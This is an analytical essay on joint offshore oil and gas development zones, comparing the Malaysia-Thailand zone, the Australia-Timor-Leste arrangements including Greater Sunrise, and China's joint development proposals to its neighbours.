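By 2019 the zone had produced 5 trillion cubic feet (about 140 billion cubic metres) of gas and 65 million barrels of condensate, a light oil that comes up with the gas (Khoo, 2019, *MTJA, an example of maritime 'Shared Prosperity'*). By then the authority had paid each government US$5 billion. That averages about US$330 million a year since production began, or roughly a thousandth of either country's economic output.

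The gas supply may matter more to the two governments than the payments. In *Energy Security in the Malaysia-Thailand Joint Development Area*, Baradari, Nopiah and colleagues (2023) report that Malaysia's main gas network received 327 million cubic feet a day from the zone in 2016. That gas first went through a treatment plant at Songkhla in southern Thailand. Malaysia thus relies on Thailand to pass on part of its supply, while Thailand relies on Petronas as a partner in every contract. Either country could disrupt the project but could not easily take it over and keep it running as before.

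Output has fallen since then. Baradari and colleagues put it at slightly over 400 billion cubic feet a year in 2015 and 2016, or about 1.1 billion a day. By September 2026 the zone could produce about 700 million cubic feet a day, more than a third less, according to a PTTEP statement published by Poosuwan (2026) on the Thai news site ThaiPublica. Block A-18-01, the successor to A-18, accounts for 300–400 million of this. Thailand's half of the block's gas meets about 4 per cent of national demand and fuels power stations in the south. Losing it would be a minor problem nationally but a more serious one for the southern provinces.

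### The end date of 2029

The 50 years run out in October 2029, though Baradari and colleagues give the year as 2028. Under Article 6(2) of the memorandum, if the two states have not settled the boundary by then, "the existing arrangement shall continue", although several writers treat the date as the point when the states must decide whether to renew. Malaysia confirmed in January 2017 that continuation is the default. The Thai cabinet took note of this that April, and the Thai government (2017) announced that both the memorandum and the authority would remain in force for as long as the boundary remained unsettled.

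This means that neither Malaysia nor Thailand can gain by stalling until 2029, as a state can when an agreement has a firm end date. The drawback is that the arrangement does nothing to hurry them towards a boundary and may even discourage one, because agreeing on a line would end the authority unless they negotiated a replacement.

The contracts presented a harder deadline because the 1990 agreement limits them to 35 years. Those signed in April 1994 for Block A-18 and for Blocks B-17 and C-19 were due to end in April 2029, while a later contract for B-17-01 runs until September 2039. The older blocks would still hold gas when their contracts ended, but companies are unlikely to pay for new wells if they might lose their rights before recovering the cost.

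When the authority sought legal advice, Malaysia's attorney-general and Thailand's Council of State, which advises the Thai government on law, both concluded that it could not extend a contract beyond 35 years but could award a new one to the same companies. For Blocks B-17 and C-19, the authority instead proposed to cancel the contract and add the area to the one for B-17-01. The gas in the two blocks lies in small, separate pockets that need many wells, and the blocks share equipment with B-17-01. The Council of State (2021), in *การบริหารสัญญาแบ่งปันผลผลิตในพื้นที่พัฒนาร่วมไทย-มาเลเซีย*, found nothing in the law against this proposal, provided that both governments approved, the contractor agreed to any change in its terms, and the enlarged contract stayed within the 35-year limit.

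The merger appears to have gone ahead. According to PTTEP's September 2026 statement, the zone has only two blocks, and B-17-01 includes fields such as Muda that used to belong to B-17.

Block A-18 received a new contract instead. On 14 September 2026 the authority formally awarded Block A-18-01, which covers the old block and some new area, to subsidiaries of PTTEP and Petronas in equal shares. The 35-year contract applies from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2060 and replaced the old one more than three years early. Both governments had approved it, according to The Star's *PETRONAS Carigali, partners secure new PSC for MTJDA BLOCK A-18-01* (2026). *Malaysia-Thailand perkukuh kerjasama tenaga dengan PSC Blok A-18* (Tarmizi, 2026) reports that the partners signed a new gas sales agreement alongside it.

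Since no contract may outlast the 1990 agreement, the award shows that both governments expect the joint arrangement to continue for decades after 2029. It also divides income more evenly. The American company Hess had held half of the old block, and its share of the profit went abroad. Companies linked to the two states now hold all the production rights in the zone and split the contractors' profit equally.

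### Whether there was a conflict to prevent

The events described in the authority's history do not suggest that Malaysia and Thailand came close to fighting over the gas, although Rahamat writes in the foreword that they could either have fought or collaborated. Both were founding members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members had agreed not to use force against one another. They had also worked together against insurgents, as Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's longest-serving prime minister, recalled in an interview for the book. When companies wanted to drill in the area both countries claimed, Thailand held back its own licensee, and both governments then stopped all exploration there. Suriname, by contrast, sent its navy to remove a rig that Guyana had licensed.

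The 1978 moratorium had already removed the most likely trigger for a clash before Malaysia and Thailand had a shared stake in the area. It might have remained effective without a joint zone, although pressure to drill would probably have grown.

The timing also counts against the idea that fear of losing income kept the peace, because the zone produced no income for 26 years after the memorandum. In a dataset that counts peaceful years from the date of signing, all 26 would be credited to the zone. The hope of future revenue may have had some effect, but nobody could be sure that the project would ever make money, especially while Triton and Texas Pacific were refusing to take part. Since 2005 the zone has earned income, but the amount is small compared with the two economies. The officials quoted in the history also do not describe a crisis in which either government considered using force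 and drew back because of the gas.

Malaysia and Thailand have had several disputes over other matters, and these offer a better test. In the mid-to-late 1980s they argued about fishing rights, and some observers thought this had damaged relations. Abu Talib Othman, Malaysia's attorney-general and later a co-chairman of the authority, insists that relations were excellent. He is not a neutral source, but the negotiations did continue and succeed. The zone did little to settle the fishing question. The Malaysian Act leaves all fishing claims as they were, and the *Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority (Standards of Petroleum Operations) Regulations 1997* only forbid contractors to interfere unjustifiably with fishing. Baradari and colleagues still list disputes over fishing rights among the region's maritime security problems. Keeping fishing out of the agreement probably helped to protect it,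 because the seizure of a trawler did not automatically lead to a dispute about gas.

The pipeline that brings the gas ashore led to a conflict between Thai citizens and their own government, which a treaty between states could not prevent. Villagers in Songkhla province opposed the pipeline and the treatment plant, and in December 2002 police broke up one of their protests in Hat Yai. The equal division between Malaysia and Thailand did not cover the burdens on villagers near the plant.

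The insurgency in Thailand's mainly Muslim southern provinces, which flared up again in 2004 close to the Malaysian border, put more strain on relations between the two governments. In 2005, the year the first gas arrived, they quarrelled openly after 131 people fled from Narathiwat into Malaysia, but production went ahead. The zone survived this security dispute, but so did trade and the rest of the relationship, and neither side threatened war. It is therefore hard to say how much sharing the gas helped to contain the dispute.

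Some evidence supports the functionalist view that joint work builds trust. Kurujit Nakornthap, a Thai official who helped negotiate the 1990 agreement and later became co-chairman, compares the early years to a marriage in which the partners do not yet trust each other. Ismail Sulaiman, the authority's first Malaysian chief executive, calls it a forced marriage. Both think that trust grew as people worked together, and the smooth handling of the 2029 deadline is consistent with this. But the trust they describe is mainly between officials who run a gas project, and it had not led to an agreed boundary by 2024.

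Thailand's dealings with Cambodia suggest that good relations matter more than the design of an agreement. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul's government cancelled a 2001 framework for joint exploration with Cambodia, as reported in ASEAN Beat's *Thailand Unilaterally Voids Maritime Boundary Agreement With Cambodia* (2026). Four months later, in September 2026, he attended the award of the new Malaysian contract. The comparison is imperfect because the Cambodian framework had never produced any income, so Thailand lost none by cancelling it.

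## Unequal partners and changing shares in the Timor Sea

Malaysia and Thailand agreed on equal shares at the start and have kept them. In the Timor Sea, the shares have changed several times, and Australia has been far stronger than its partner, Timor-Leste (formerly East Timor), since that country became independent in 2002. Timor-Leste has a land area of about 15,000 square kilometres, while Australia has 7.7 million. Even so, Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise, the area's largest known gas resource, rose from 18 per cent in 2003 to at least 70 per cent in 2018. The two governments' boundary dispute grew worse while they were sharing income from other fields, but they pursued it by legal means.

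### The gap in the 1972 boundary

In October 1972 Australia and Indonesia drew a seabed boundary along the southern edge of the Timor Trough, which is 2,840 metres deep on average and lies much closer to Timor than to Australia. The line followed the principle of natural prolongation and left Australia with most of the seabed between the two coasts.

The eastern half of Timor was then a Portuguese colony, so the negotiators left a break in the line opposite it, which became known as the Timor Gap. They expected Australia and Portugal to fill it, but the two governments never opened formal talks. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018) gives the fullest neutral history of what followed.

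Companies discovered the two fields that make up Greater Sunrise in 1974. The same year, a revolution in Lisbon began Portugal's withdrawal from its colonies. East Timor declared independence in November 1975, and Indonesia occupied it soon after. A Timorese truth commission later put deaths between 1974 and 1999 at a minimum of 102,800, plus or minus 12,000.

Australia now had to settle the gap with Indonesia, which it could not do while denying that Indonesia owned East Timor's coast. Whatever its other motives, it recognized the annexation as a fact in January 1978. That December its foreign minister announced that starting boundary negotiations would amount to full legal recognition, and formal talks opened in February 1979.

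### Three areas shared with Indonesia

The talks lasted ten years. By then UNCLOS had weakened claims based on geology, so Indonesia had little reason to accept another line along the trough. Australia had already granted recognition by starting the talks and could no longer withhold it in return for better terms. In December 1989 the two governments gave up on a boundary and signed the Timor Gap Treaty, which divided the seabed into three areas:

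- Area A, in the middle, came under a joint authority, and the two states split its revenue equally.
- Area B, nearest Australia, came under Australian control, with 10 per cent of the revenue going to Indonesia.
- Area C, nearest Timor, came under Indonesian control, with 10 per cent of the revenue going to Australia.

Area A lay entirely on Timor's side of the median line, so Australia received half the income from seabed that a modern court might well have awarded to its neighbour. In a 1997 treaty, Australia and Indonesia drew a boundary for fishing and other uses of the water that broadly followed the median line. The treaty never took effect, but Australia says both governments observe it.

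The 1989 treaty had limited value for keeping the peace. It suspended a disagreement between Australia and Indonesia, which were not close to war, while a guerrilla conflict continued in East Timor, whose seabed they were dividing. The Timorese had no seat in the joint authority and no share of their own.

The East Timorese voted for independence in a referendum in August 1999. The violence that followed killed more than a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's infrastructure. Australia organized and led the international force sent to stop it. Indonesia had consented to the force, but the episode badly strained its relations with Australia, its partner in the zone. This is weak evidence about whether a shared stake restrains states, because the zone's only large field, Bayu-Undan, was five years from production and neither partner had much income to lose.

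### Ninety per cent of the zone, 18 per cent of Greater Sunrise

Indonesia renounced its claim to East Timor in October 1999, and its treaty with Australia lapsed. The United Nations, which governed the territory until independence, first agreed with Australia to keep the old terms. In July 2001 it negotiated new ones, under which the former Area A would become the Joint Petroleum Development Area and East Timor would receive 90 per cent of the area's revenue, instead of the 50 per cent that Indonesia had received. On 20 May 2002, the day Timor-Leste became independent, it signed the Timor Sea Treaty with Australia, which kept the same split.

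Timor-Leste's bargaining position had improved because the new state did not have to accept Indonesia's deal with Australia. Companies had found the Bayu-Undan gas field in 1995 under contracts issued by the old joint authority, and they needed a lawful successor to honour them. Australia needed one too if it wanted the gas. But Timor-Leste was very poor and could not wait long for revenue. It also could not take Australia to court over the boundary, because in March 2002, two months before independence, Australia had excluded boundary disputes from binding proceedings, as UNCLOS allowed.

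The generous split also covered less than it seemed to, because Greater Sunrise lies across the zone's eastern edge. In an annex to the 2002 treaty, the two governments agreed to treat 20.1 per cent of the field as part of the zone and the other 79.9 per cent as Australian. Timor-Leste's share of the whole field was therefore

0.201 × 0.90 = 0.181, or about 18 per cent.

Australia would receive the remaining 82 per cent, made up of the 79.9 per cent outside the zone and a tenth of the part inside it. In March 2003 the two governments signed a detailed agreement to run the field as a single project on this basis. The agreement had a without-prejudice clause, so the 79.9 per cent figure served only to divide the money.

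The order of events suggests that Australia obtained that signature by withholding its ratification of the Timor Sea Treaty. Timor-Leste had ratified the treaty in December 2002. Australia did so on 2 April 2003, only 27 days after Timor-Leste signed the agreement on Greater Sunrise. Timor-Leste's main source of revenue depended on Australia's ratification, and with almost no other income, its government would have found it hard to hold out.

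Timor-Leste in turn withheld ratification of the Greater Sunrise agreement until its parliament approved it in February 2007. Without that approval, the companies had no secure basis for spending billions of dollars on the field.

### Half the field in return for a freeze

The two governments held talks on a permanent boundary in November 2003 and April 2004, but soon turned to negotiating over money instead. In January 2006 they signed a treaty that split the revenue from Greater Sunrise equally. Timor-Leste also gained control over fishing and other uses of the water in the joint zone. In return, it agreed to a freeze on boundary claims for the life of the treaty, which was 50 years from its entry into force in 2007. The treaty also extended the life of the joint zone to match.

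Timor-Leste could now bargain for longer than it could in 2003, because Bayu-Undan had begun producing light oil and petroleum gas in 2004 and given the government an income. Australia also needed Timorese ratification before Greater Sunrise could be developed. Timor-Leste used this leverage to raise its share from 18 to 50 per cent, but the boundary did not move. A freeze on the boundary dispute preserved Australia's legal position for two generations and left it free to keep developing the Laminaria, Corallina and Buffalo fields, just west of the joint zone, without sharing the proceeds.

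Either government could end the treaty if the two had not approved a development plan for Greater Sunrise within six years. They never approved one, mainly because they could not agree on where to send the gas. One option was a pipeline to a liquefaction plant at Darwin, in Australia, but Timor-Leste wanted a pipeline to a new plant on its own south coast.

The stakes of that choice were already clear from Bayu-Undan, whose owners completed a 500-kilometre pipeline to Darwin in 2006. Most of the onshore jobs and other onshore benefits went to Australia. The conciliation report gives no total for these benefits because the two sides dispute their size.

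Timor-Leste received about 90% of the revenue from the wells themselves, close to the agreed 90:10 split. La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group, calculated in 2018 that the shared area had earned about US$21.4 billion for Timor-Leste and US$2.4 billion for Australia. The Permanent Court of Arbitration gives US$23.5 billion and US$2.4 billion for the Bayu-Undan field alone up to early 2017. The two counts must define revenue differently, since one field cannot have earned more than the whole area.

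La'o Hamutuk's figures work out to more than US$16,000 for each of Timor-Leste's 1.3 million people and just under US$100 for each Australian. Probably few states have ever depended as heavily on a joint zone as Timor-Leste. It paid its petroleum income into a national savings fund, which covered 82 per cent of the government's budget in 2016.

### The spying allegations and the lawsuits

Timor-Leste alleges that Australian spies bugged its cabinet office during the negotiations on the 2006 treaty, as reported in the Busselton Mail's *Australia loses attempt to knock out East Timor's maritime boundary complaint*. If so, Australia may have learned the worst terms Timor-Leste would accept. On Fearon's account of bargaining, that knowledge would have made a breakdown less likely, but it would also have let Australia offer barely enough to get Timor-Leste to sign. A partner that later discovers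 such spying may repudiate the treaty.

Timor-Leste gained more options in February 2013, when it became a party to UNCLOS and the six-year period for approving a plan for Greater Sunrise expired. In April it began an arbitration against Australia, challenging the validity of the 2006 treaty because of how it was negotiated.

In December 2013 Timor-Leste also sued Australia in the International Court of Justice over documents and data that Australia had seized from the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers. Timor-Leste said they included correspondence about the arbitration. The Court ordered interim measures in March 2014. A year later Australia said it wished to return the material, and Timor-Leste dropped the case in June 2015.

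A second arbitration followed that September, on whether Timor-Leste had any jurisdiction over the part of the Darwin pipeline inside the joint zone. Australia meanwhile refused to reopen talks on the boundary, and its prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, rejected a request to do so in 2016.

### How the conciliation worked

On 11 April 2016 Timor-Leste started the first compulsory conciliation under UNCLOS, a procedure that Cambodia and Thailand have since entered. A state that has excluded boundary disputes from binding proceedings can still face conciliation if the dispute arose after the convention came into force and negotiations have not settled it within a reasonable time.

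Compulsory conciliation was a compromise. When governments negotiated the convention in the 1970s, some wanted judges to decide sea boundaries and others rejected any binding procedure. In 1979 the chairman of the group working on the problem concluded that only compulsory conciliation stood a chance of being accepted. A state cannot stop the process by staying away, but it does not have to follow the conciliators' recommendations.

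Timor-Leste and Australia each chose two members of the commission, and the Danish ambassador Peter Taksøe-Jensen became its chairman. Australia immediately objected that the commission had no power to hear the case, relying partly on the freeze in the 2006 treaty. Phan (2016), in *The Precedent Setting Timor Leste and Australia UNCLOS Case*, sets out Australia's two other arguments. Australia said the dispute dated from 2002, while the convention had applied between the two countries only since 2013. It also denied that there had been real negotiations on the boundary.

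In September 2016 the commission unanimously decided that it could proceed. It accepted that the 2006 treaty froze boundary claims but held that this was not an agreement to seek a settlement. The decision was the only one in the conciliation that bound the two states. The commission believed the later agreement would have been impossible if it had put off dealing with Australia's objections, because Australia needed to trust the process before it would bargain.

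The commission then worked more like a mediator than a court. It met the two delegations mostly separately and in private, and each side controlled what the other could learn from its papers. Neither could use anything said in these meetings in later litigation, and a government could accept a proposal without accepting its legal reasoning. These rules worked much like a without-prejudice clause.

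In October 2016 the commission proposed measures to build confidence. The following January Timor-Leste moved to end the 2006 treaty, which the two foreign ministers and the commission announced jointly. Both arbitrations also ended. The 2002 treaty stayed in force, so income from Bayu-Undan continued.

Timor-Leste took a considerable risk by ending the 2006 treaty. The 2003 agreement on Greater Sunrise was still in force, so on paper Timor-Leste's share of the field fell from 50 per cent back to 18 per cent. It gained the right to pursue a boundary, with no guarantee of getting one.

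The commission first explored each side's position on the boundary and put forward ideas in March 2017. It later brought revenue and the management of Greater Sunrise into the talks, so each government could trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. On 30 August 2017, exactly 18 years after the independence referendum, the two governments agreed in Copenhagen on a package that covered all three subjects.

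The convention allows a commission twelve months, but this one needed more time, and both governments agreed to extend its work. The last open question was whether the pipeline would go to Darwin or Timor-Leste. The governments had planned to decide by 15 December 2017, with 1 February 2018 as a fallback. They missed both dates, even after the commission brought in an independent expert to compare the options, and signed the treaty on 6 March 2018 without a decision on the pipeline.

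Australia probably had several reasons for agreeing to settle after years of refusing to talk. If the talks had failed, the commission would have had to report its own conclusions on the law. The report would not have bound Australia, but it could have embarrassed a government that urged other states to respect the law of the sea. The commission considered it very important to keep open the possibility of such a report. Australia also told the commission that a stable and prosperous Timor-Leste was in Australia's interest and that the dispute had harmed the wider relationship. Australia could also no longer rely on the freeze in the 2006 treaty, which had ended.

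### The 2018 boundary and the split of Greater Sunrise

The treaty set a seabed boundary whose southern part runs along or close to the median line. Under the package reproduced in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Timor-Leste and Australia sign new Maritime Boundaries Treaty* (2018), Australia gave up all future revenue from Bayu-Undan, Kitan and Buffalo. This cost it fairly little, since its share of Bayu-Undan was only 10 per cent and the field was expected to be depleted around 2022. Timor-Leste gave up any claim to compensation for what Australia had already earned.

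Joint ownership survived only at Greater Sunrise. The boundary turns to cross the field and divides it in roughly the same proportions as the revenue, but the two states exercise their rights over the whole field together. Greater Sunrise therefore fits O'Brien's category of zones with a settled boundary running through them. In the treaty, Timor-Leste and Australia (2018) gave daily regulation of the field to a Timorese government agency that reports to a joint board, and neither state may withdraw on its own.

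Timor-Leste gets 70 per cent of the revenue if the gas is piped there and 80 per cent if it is piped to Australia. The difference compensates whichever country does not get the processing plant.

| Terms | Timor-Leste | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 agreement | 18% | 82% |
| 2006 treaty | 50% | 50% |
| 2018 treaty, pipeline to Timor-Leste | 70% | 30% |
| 2018 treaty, pipeline to Darwin | 80% | 20% |

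These percentages apply only to the two governments' revenue from production, including taxes and their share of output, before the gas enters a pipeline. They do not show which option earns Timor-Leste more, because the choice of plant also affects how much revenue there is to divide. Suppose the governments' revenue would be 100 if the gas went to Darwin, but only 80 if it had to support an expensive new plant in Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste would receive 80 in the first case and 56 in the second. The second option would be worth more to Timor-Leste only if it gained more than 24 from jobs, taxes and new industry.

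### Greater Sunrise in late 2026

More than fifty years after its discovery, the field has produced no gas. It holds an estimated 5.1 trillion cubic feet (about 144 billion cubic metres) of gas and 226 million barrels of condensate, according to Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Exit Sends East Timor Searching for Greater Sunrise Partner* (2026). That is about as much gas as the Malaysia–Thailand zone had produced by 2019.

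The pipeline dispute has moved in Timor-Leste's favour. In November 2025 the Australian company Woodside, which had been leading the project, agreed to work on a plant in Timor-Leste. The Government of Timor-Leste's *Nova era de cooperação surge para a Greater Sunrise* quotes Woodside's then chief executive, Meg O'Neill, as saying that they still had to settle the pipeline's route and a commercial structure that would attract lenders.

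Australia followed with its own offer in January 2026. In the PM Transcripts' *Joint declaration on establishing a Parseria Foun Ba Era Foun* (2026), the two prime ministers acknowledged Timor-Leste's commitment to processing the gas onshore, and Australia promised to support any commercially viable plan consistent with the treaty. Australia also offered to pay 10 per cent of the two governments' total revenue from the field, out of its own share, into an infrastructure fund for Timor-Leste. If the gas is piped to Timor-Leste, this would leave Australia with 20 per cent and bring Timor-Leste's total benefit to 80 per cent, the share the treaty gives it if the gas is piped to Darwin.

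Timor-Leste's petroleum minister announced in September that the two governments had completed the last round of negotiations on the field's legal terms, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Greater Sunrise Gas Project Targets 2029 Investment Decision* (2026). The governments still had to sign a petroleum code, a production-sharing contract and a set of tax rules. In October, President José Ramos-Horta expected the first signatures early in 2027.

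Woodside nevertheless agreed on 27 October 2026 to sell its 33.44 per cent stake to Timor GAP, Timor-Leste's national oil company. Timor GAP already held 56.56 per cent and had arranged in September to buy the last 10 per cent from Japan's Osaka Gas. Woodside will receive only US$13.71 million when the sale closes, according to Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Agrees to Sell Greater Sunrise Stake to TIMOR GAP* (2026). Another US$11.29 million is due after a final investment decision, and the remaining US$175 million after the first cargo of liquefied gas.

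The terms suggest that Woodside placed little value on a field that might never be developed. The Lowy Institute's *Greater Sunrise*, an analysis published the next day, estimates that the stake would have cost US$378–391 million at the prices Shell and ConocoPhillips received for theirs in 2018 and 2019. It also says that analysts have questioned the commercial case for Timor-Leste's plan.

In November, Prime Minister Xanana Gusmão repeated in parliament that Timor-Leste would process the gas at home. RTP's *Desenvolvimento petrolífero é verdadeira independência para povo timorense* (2026) describes Timor GAP as already owning the whole project, but Woodside expects its sale to close in the first half of 2027.

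Timor GAP plans a plant at Natarbora, on the south coast, to produce 5 million tonnes of liquefied gas a year. The government hopes for an investment decision by 2029 and first gas in 2034 or 2035. It is looking for an experienced company to run the field, and an adviser to the project says Middle Eastern and Japanese firms have shown interest. On 3 December the government signed a memorandum with the American firm CB&I for help with its gas projects, including the infrastructure at Natarbora, according to Executive Digest's *Governo timorense assina acordo para impulsionar projetos do gás* (2026). These steps do not secure the billions of dollars the project needs.

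Delays in developing Greater Sunrise matter more to Timor-Leste than to Australia. The International Monetary Fund has warned that, under current policies, Timor-Leste's petroleum savings could run out in the late 2030s, only a few years after the hoped-for start of gas production. Timor-Leste has won most of what it asked for over Greater Sunrise, but its larger share cannot fund its budget until the field is developed.

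### Why neither side used force

The case shows that shared income does not always settle disputes. Money flowed from 2004 onwards, yet the boundary dispute grew from stalled talks into two arbitrations, a case at the International Court of Justice and a conciliation. Such disputes need not turn violent either, as the two governments kept this one within the law.

Timor-Leste had a great deal to lose from a breakdown, and the way it pursued the dispute suggests that it took care to protect its income. It challenged the 2006 treaty, which mainly concerned a field that was earning nothing, and left in place the 2002 treaty, which covered the production that funded most of its budget. Its legal campaign also intensified as Bayu-Undan neared exhaustion, which fits the prediction that a shared stake does less to restrain conflict as the field empties. But the spying allegations emerged and Timor-Leste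 gained new rights under UNCLOS in the same years, and these developments could explain the timing equally well.

The income can hardly have kept Australia from using force, because less than US$100 a head over more than a decade is trivial for a rich country. If Australia did hold back, it must have had other reasons.

Australia developed the Laminaria, Corallina and Buffalo fields just outside the zone's western edge, where the boundary was also unsettled, and did not share the income. Timor-Leste did not use force over those fields either, although conflict should have been more likely there if the shared stake had been preventing it inside the zone.

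The gap in power explains more. Timor-Leste could not realistically have driven Australia out of the Timor Sea. In the earlier example of a hypothetical oilfield, where a war costs each side 25, a state with no chance of winning would expect −25 from fighting, so it would do better to accept any division, even one that left it nothing. Australia had little reason to attack a neighbour that could not stop it from drilling.

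Military power does not explain the terms, because Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise roughly quadrupled while Australia remained overwhelmingly stronger. Timor-Leste gained by withholding signatures that investors needed and by using legal procedures that Australia could not block. These methods work only against a state that cares about investors, the law and its reputation.

Australia also had reasons to want Timor-Leste to succeed. It had led the force that ended the violence of 1999, and the two countries cooperate on defence and policing. In August 2026, Ramos-Horta proposed that they share the work and cost of maritime patrols in connection with Greater Sunrise (Executive Digest, *PR timorense defende parceria estratégica com a Austrália para segurança marítima*, 2026). Governments that see each other as military threats do not usually plan joint patrols. Good relations did not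 prevent the alleged spying or the lawsuits, but they make it unlikely that either government seriously considered force.

Competition with China has probably made Australia more generous. Offshore Engineer's *Australia and Timor-Leste Push to Advance Greater Sunrise Gas Field* (2026) notes that China was courting Timor-Leste when Australia offered the infrastructure fund. Ramos-Horta has said that his country would welcome Chinese finance for the project, though the Lowy Institute has published an argument that China is unlikely to provide it. In describing the fund, the two prime ministers stressed the importance of an established operator that both governments endorse. Woodside would easily have qualified, but a Chinese state company might not, so the search for Woodside's replacement could strain the partnership more than the choice of pipeline did.

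## Why agreeing to share can look like giving up the claim in the East and South China Seas

In the Gulf of Thailand and the Timor Sea, the partners argued about where the boundary should run but accepted that the seabed they shared was in dispute. China and its neighbours often disagree about whether an area is in dispute at all. China proposed joint development to Japan in 1979 and later to the Philippines and Vietnam, but it has no working joint zone with any of them.

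### What a signature concedes

A without-prejudice clause protects a state's claim in court, but by agreeing to a joint zone, the state still acknowledges that its neighbour has a claim too. If both governments agreed that the seabed belonged to one of them, they would have no dispute to set aside.

Malaysia and Thailand conceded almost nothing by acknowledging a dispute, because both already spoke of an overlap. A government that denies any dispute exists concedes much more. Whatever the clause provides, that government can hardly go on denying a dispute it has formally agreed to set aside. Its rival gains recognition as a claimant as soon as the two sign, even if nobody ever finds oil.

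For a decade, Indonesia insisted that it had no overlapping claims with China. Then, in November 2024, President Prabowo Subianto and China's leader, Xi Jinping, issued a joint statement that did not establish a zone but mentioned "joint development in areas of overlapping claims". Syailendra writes in a 2026 essay for the Lowy Institute that this appeared to concede an overlap, and that Indonesian officials then had to explain that China's claims had no basis in international law.

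In principle, a state could be paid for such a concession with a larger share of the oil, as Fearon's and Powell's arguments about indivisible goods suggest. Suppose a field is worth 100, and signing weakens state B's claim by an amount that B values at 60. If state A also values the recognition at 60, B can take 80 of the income and come out 20 ahead, while A gets 20 in income plus the recognition. But B may also suffer losses that bring A no benefit, for example if voters bring down the government that signed or a court strikes down the agreement. If B's total loss is 170, even the whole field and a further payment of 60 from A would not cover it. The income can still be divided, but accepting a share of it also implies something about who owns the seabed.

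### China's case for shelving disputes

China's policy, which goes back to its former leader Deng Xiaoping, is known as "setting aside disputes and pursuing joint development". Nguyen Dang, in *Joint development and China's bargaining strategies*, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's explanation of it, which has four parts:

1. The territory in question belongs to China.
2. If the time is not ripe for a full solution, the states can postpone discussing sovereignty without giving it up.
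3. They can develop the disputed territory together in the meantime.
4. Cooperation will improve mutual understanding and help them settle ownership eventually.

The last three parts closely resemble the functionalist case for joint zones anywhere, but the first causes trouble. In April 1988 Deng told the Philippine president, Corazon Aquino, that the parties could explore joint development of the Spratly Islands "under the premise of admitting China's sovereignty over them". A government that agreed to those terms would concede the islands themselves, which is far more than acknowledging a dispute.

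Chinese officials have since described the policy in milder terms. In 2022 a foreign ministry spokesman said that joint development with the Philippines would not prejudice either side's maritime claims. The ministry can also point out that the disputes are unlikely to be settled soon and that UNCLOS encourages provisional arrangements. In China's view, its neighbours have used the delay to strengthen their positions by licensing and drilling in waters it claims, while it has held back. Nguyen Dang confirms that China has not produced oil or gas in the disputed parts of the South China Sea.

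Restraint in production has not prevented confrontations at sea. In May 2014 China placed a drilling rig near the Paracel Islands, which Vietnam also claims. According to Meierding, the two countries' ships rammed each other and a Vietnamese fishing boat sank. Nguyen Dang lists many cases in which Chinese vessels obstructed surveys or drilling by Vietnam and the Philippines, and argues that this pressure and the offers of joint development are parts of one bargaining strategy. China wants its neighbours to stop drilling alone, and it needs their consent to gain access to areas they control.

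Critics object most strongly to joint development in the areas where China proposes it. China's nine-dash line, drawn on maps without an official explanation of its legal meaning, encloses about 90 per cent of the South China Sea and cuts across its neighbours' exclusive economic zones. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that the line gave China no legal right to the resources inside it. China rejects the ruling. For a state that accepts the ruling, joint development within 200 nautical miles of its own coast means giving away part of what it already owns. Syailendra complains that China asks other states to share their rights while presenting its own claim as indivisible.

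Vietnam's conduct suggests that this objection is more than an excuse. Vietnam refuses to discuss joint development with China at Vanguard Bank, which it says lies entirely within its own zone and shelf. But it has been willing to discuss what it calls "cooperation for mutual development" off the mouth of the Gulf of Tonkin, where the two countries have yet to agree on a boundary. Although a working group had met 14 times by December 2024, the talks have produced no joint project, so accepting that an overlap exists is not enough to produce one.

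### Warships at the Chunxiao gas field

The coasts of China and Japan are less than 400 nautical miles apart across the East China Sea. Japan wants the median line as the boundary, while China relies on natural prolongation to claim the shelf beyond it as far as the Okinawa Trough. The Chinese government therefore considers the seabed east of the median line disputed and the seabed west of it Chinese. *China's Oil and Gas Development in the East China Sea* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the western side as "undisputed waters" where China had worked since the 1970s, and says that Japan raised no objection until 2004.

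Japanese officials told Nguyen Dang that Japan insists on the median line but has not abandoned its claim to a full 200 nautical miles, which would reach further west. AMTI, a Washington research project on Asian maritime disputes, reports in *Beijing Keeps Busy in East China Sea Oil and Gas* that Japan also argues that some of the gas lies on both sides of the line and should be shared. The argument over the word "disputed" matters legally because the duty of restraint in UNCLOS covers only areas where claims overlap.

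The roles are reversed at the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands. Japan controls them and maintains that there is no question of sovereignty to resolve. China also claims them, and in 1979 it proposed joint development with Japan in the waters next to them.

Chinese companies found oil and gas at Chunxiao, just west of the median line, in 1995. Meierding writes that they set up a production platform there in 2003, less than two kilometres from the line. According to Nguyen Dang, Japan discovered a platform at the field in May 2004. Japan feared that the wells would drain gas from its side of the line and asked China for data about the field. China refused, and Japan then hired a Norwegian ship to carry out its own survey.

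The dispute soon involved warships. In November 2004 Japan identified a Chinese submarine in its waters, and in January 2005 two Chinese destroyers moved into the Chunxiao area. Destroyers also reportedly tailed the survey ship. In July 2005 Japan awarded drilling rights to a Japanese company, Teikoku Oil, and in September five Chinese naval vessels appeared at the gas field. Japan warned that it would begin exploratory drilling unless China slowed its work there, and China delayed the project.

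Japan and China had been holding talks since October 2004. A year later Japan proposed joint development of Chunxiao and three other fields near the line, while China still wanted to share the waters around the Senkakus. Each government asked to share an area that the other controlled and did not regard as disputed.

### The 2008 understanding

On 18 June 2008, after 11 or 12 rounds of talks, the governments announced two understandings. The first created a joint development zone straddling the median line. It covered about 2,600 square kilometres, a little over a third the size of the Malaysia–Thailand zone. This was a concession by China, because part of the zone lay on the side it considered undisputed.

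*Understanding on Japan-China Joint Development in the East China Sea* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2008) defines the zone with seven coordinates but leaves almost everything else open, with no formula for dividing income and no joint authority. The two sides were to choose drilling sites together, on the principle of "mutual benefit", and then negotiate a binding agreement. The 1979 memorandum between Malaysia and Thailand was also brief, but those governments agreed on equal shares and a body to run the zone.

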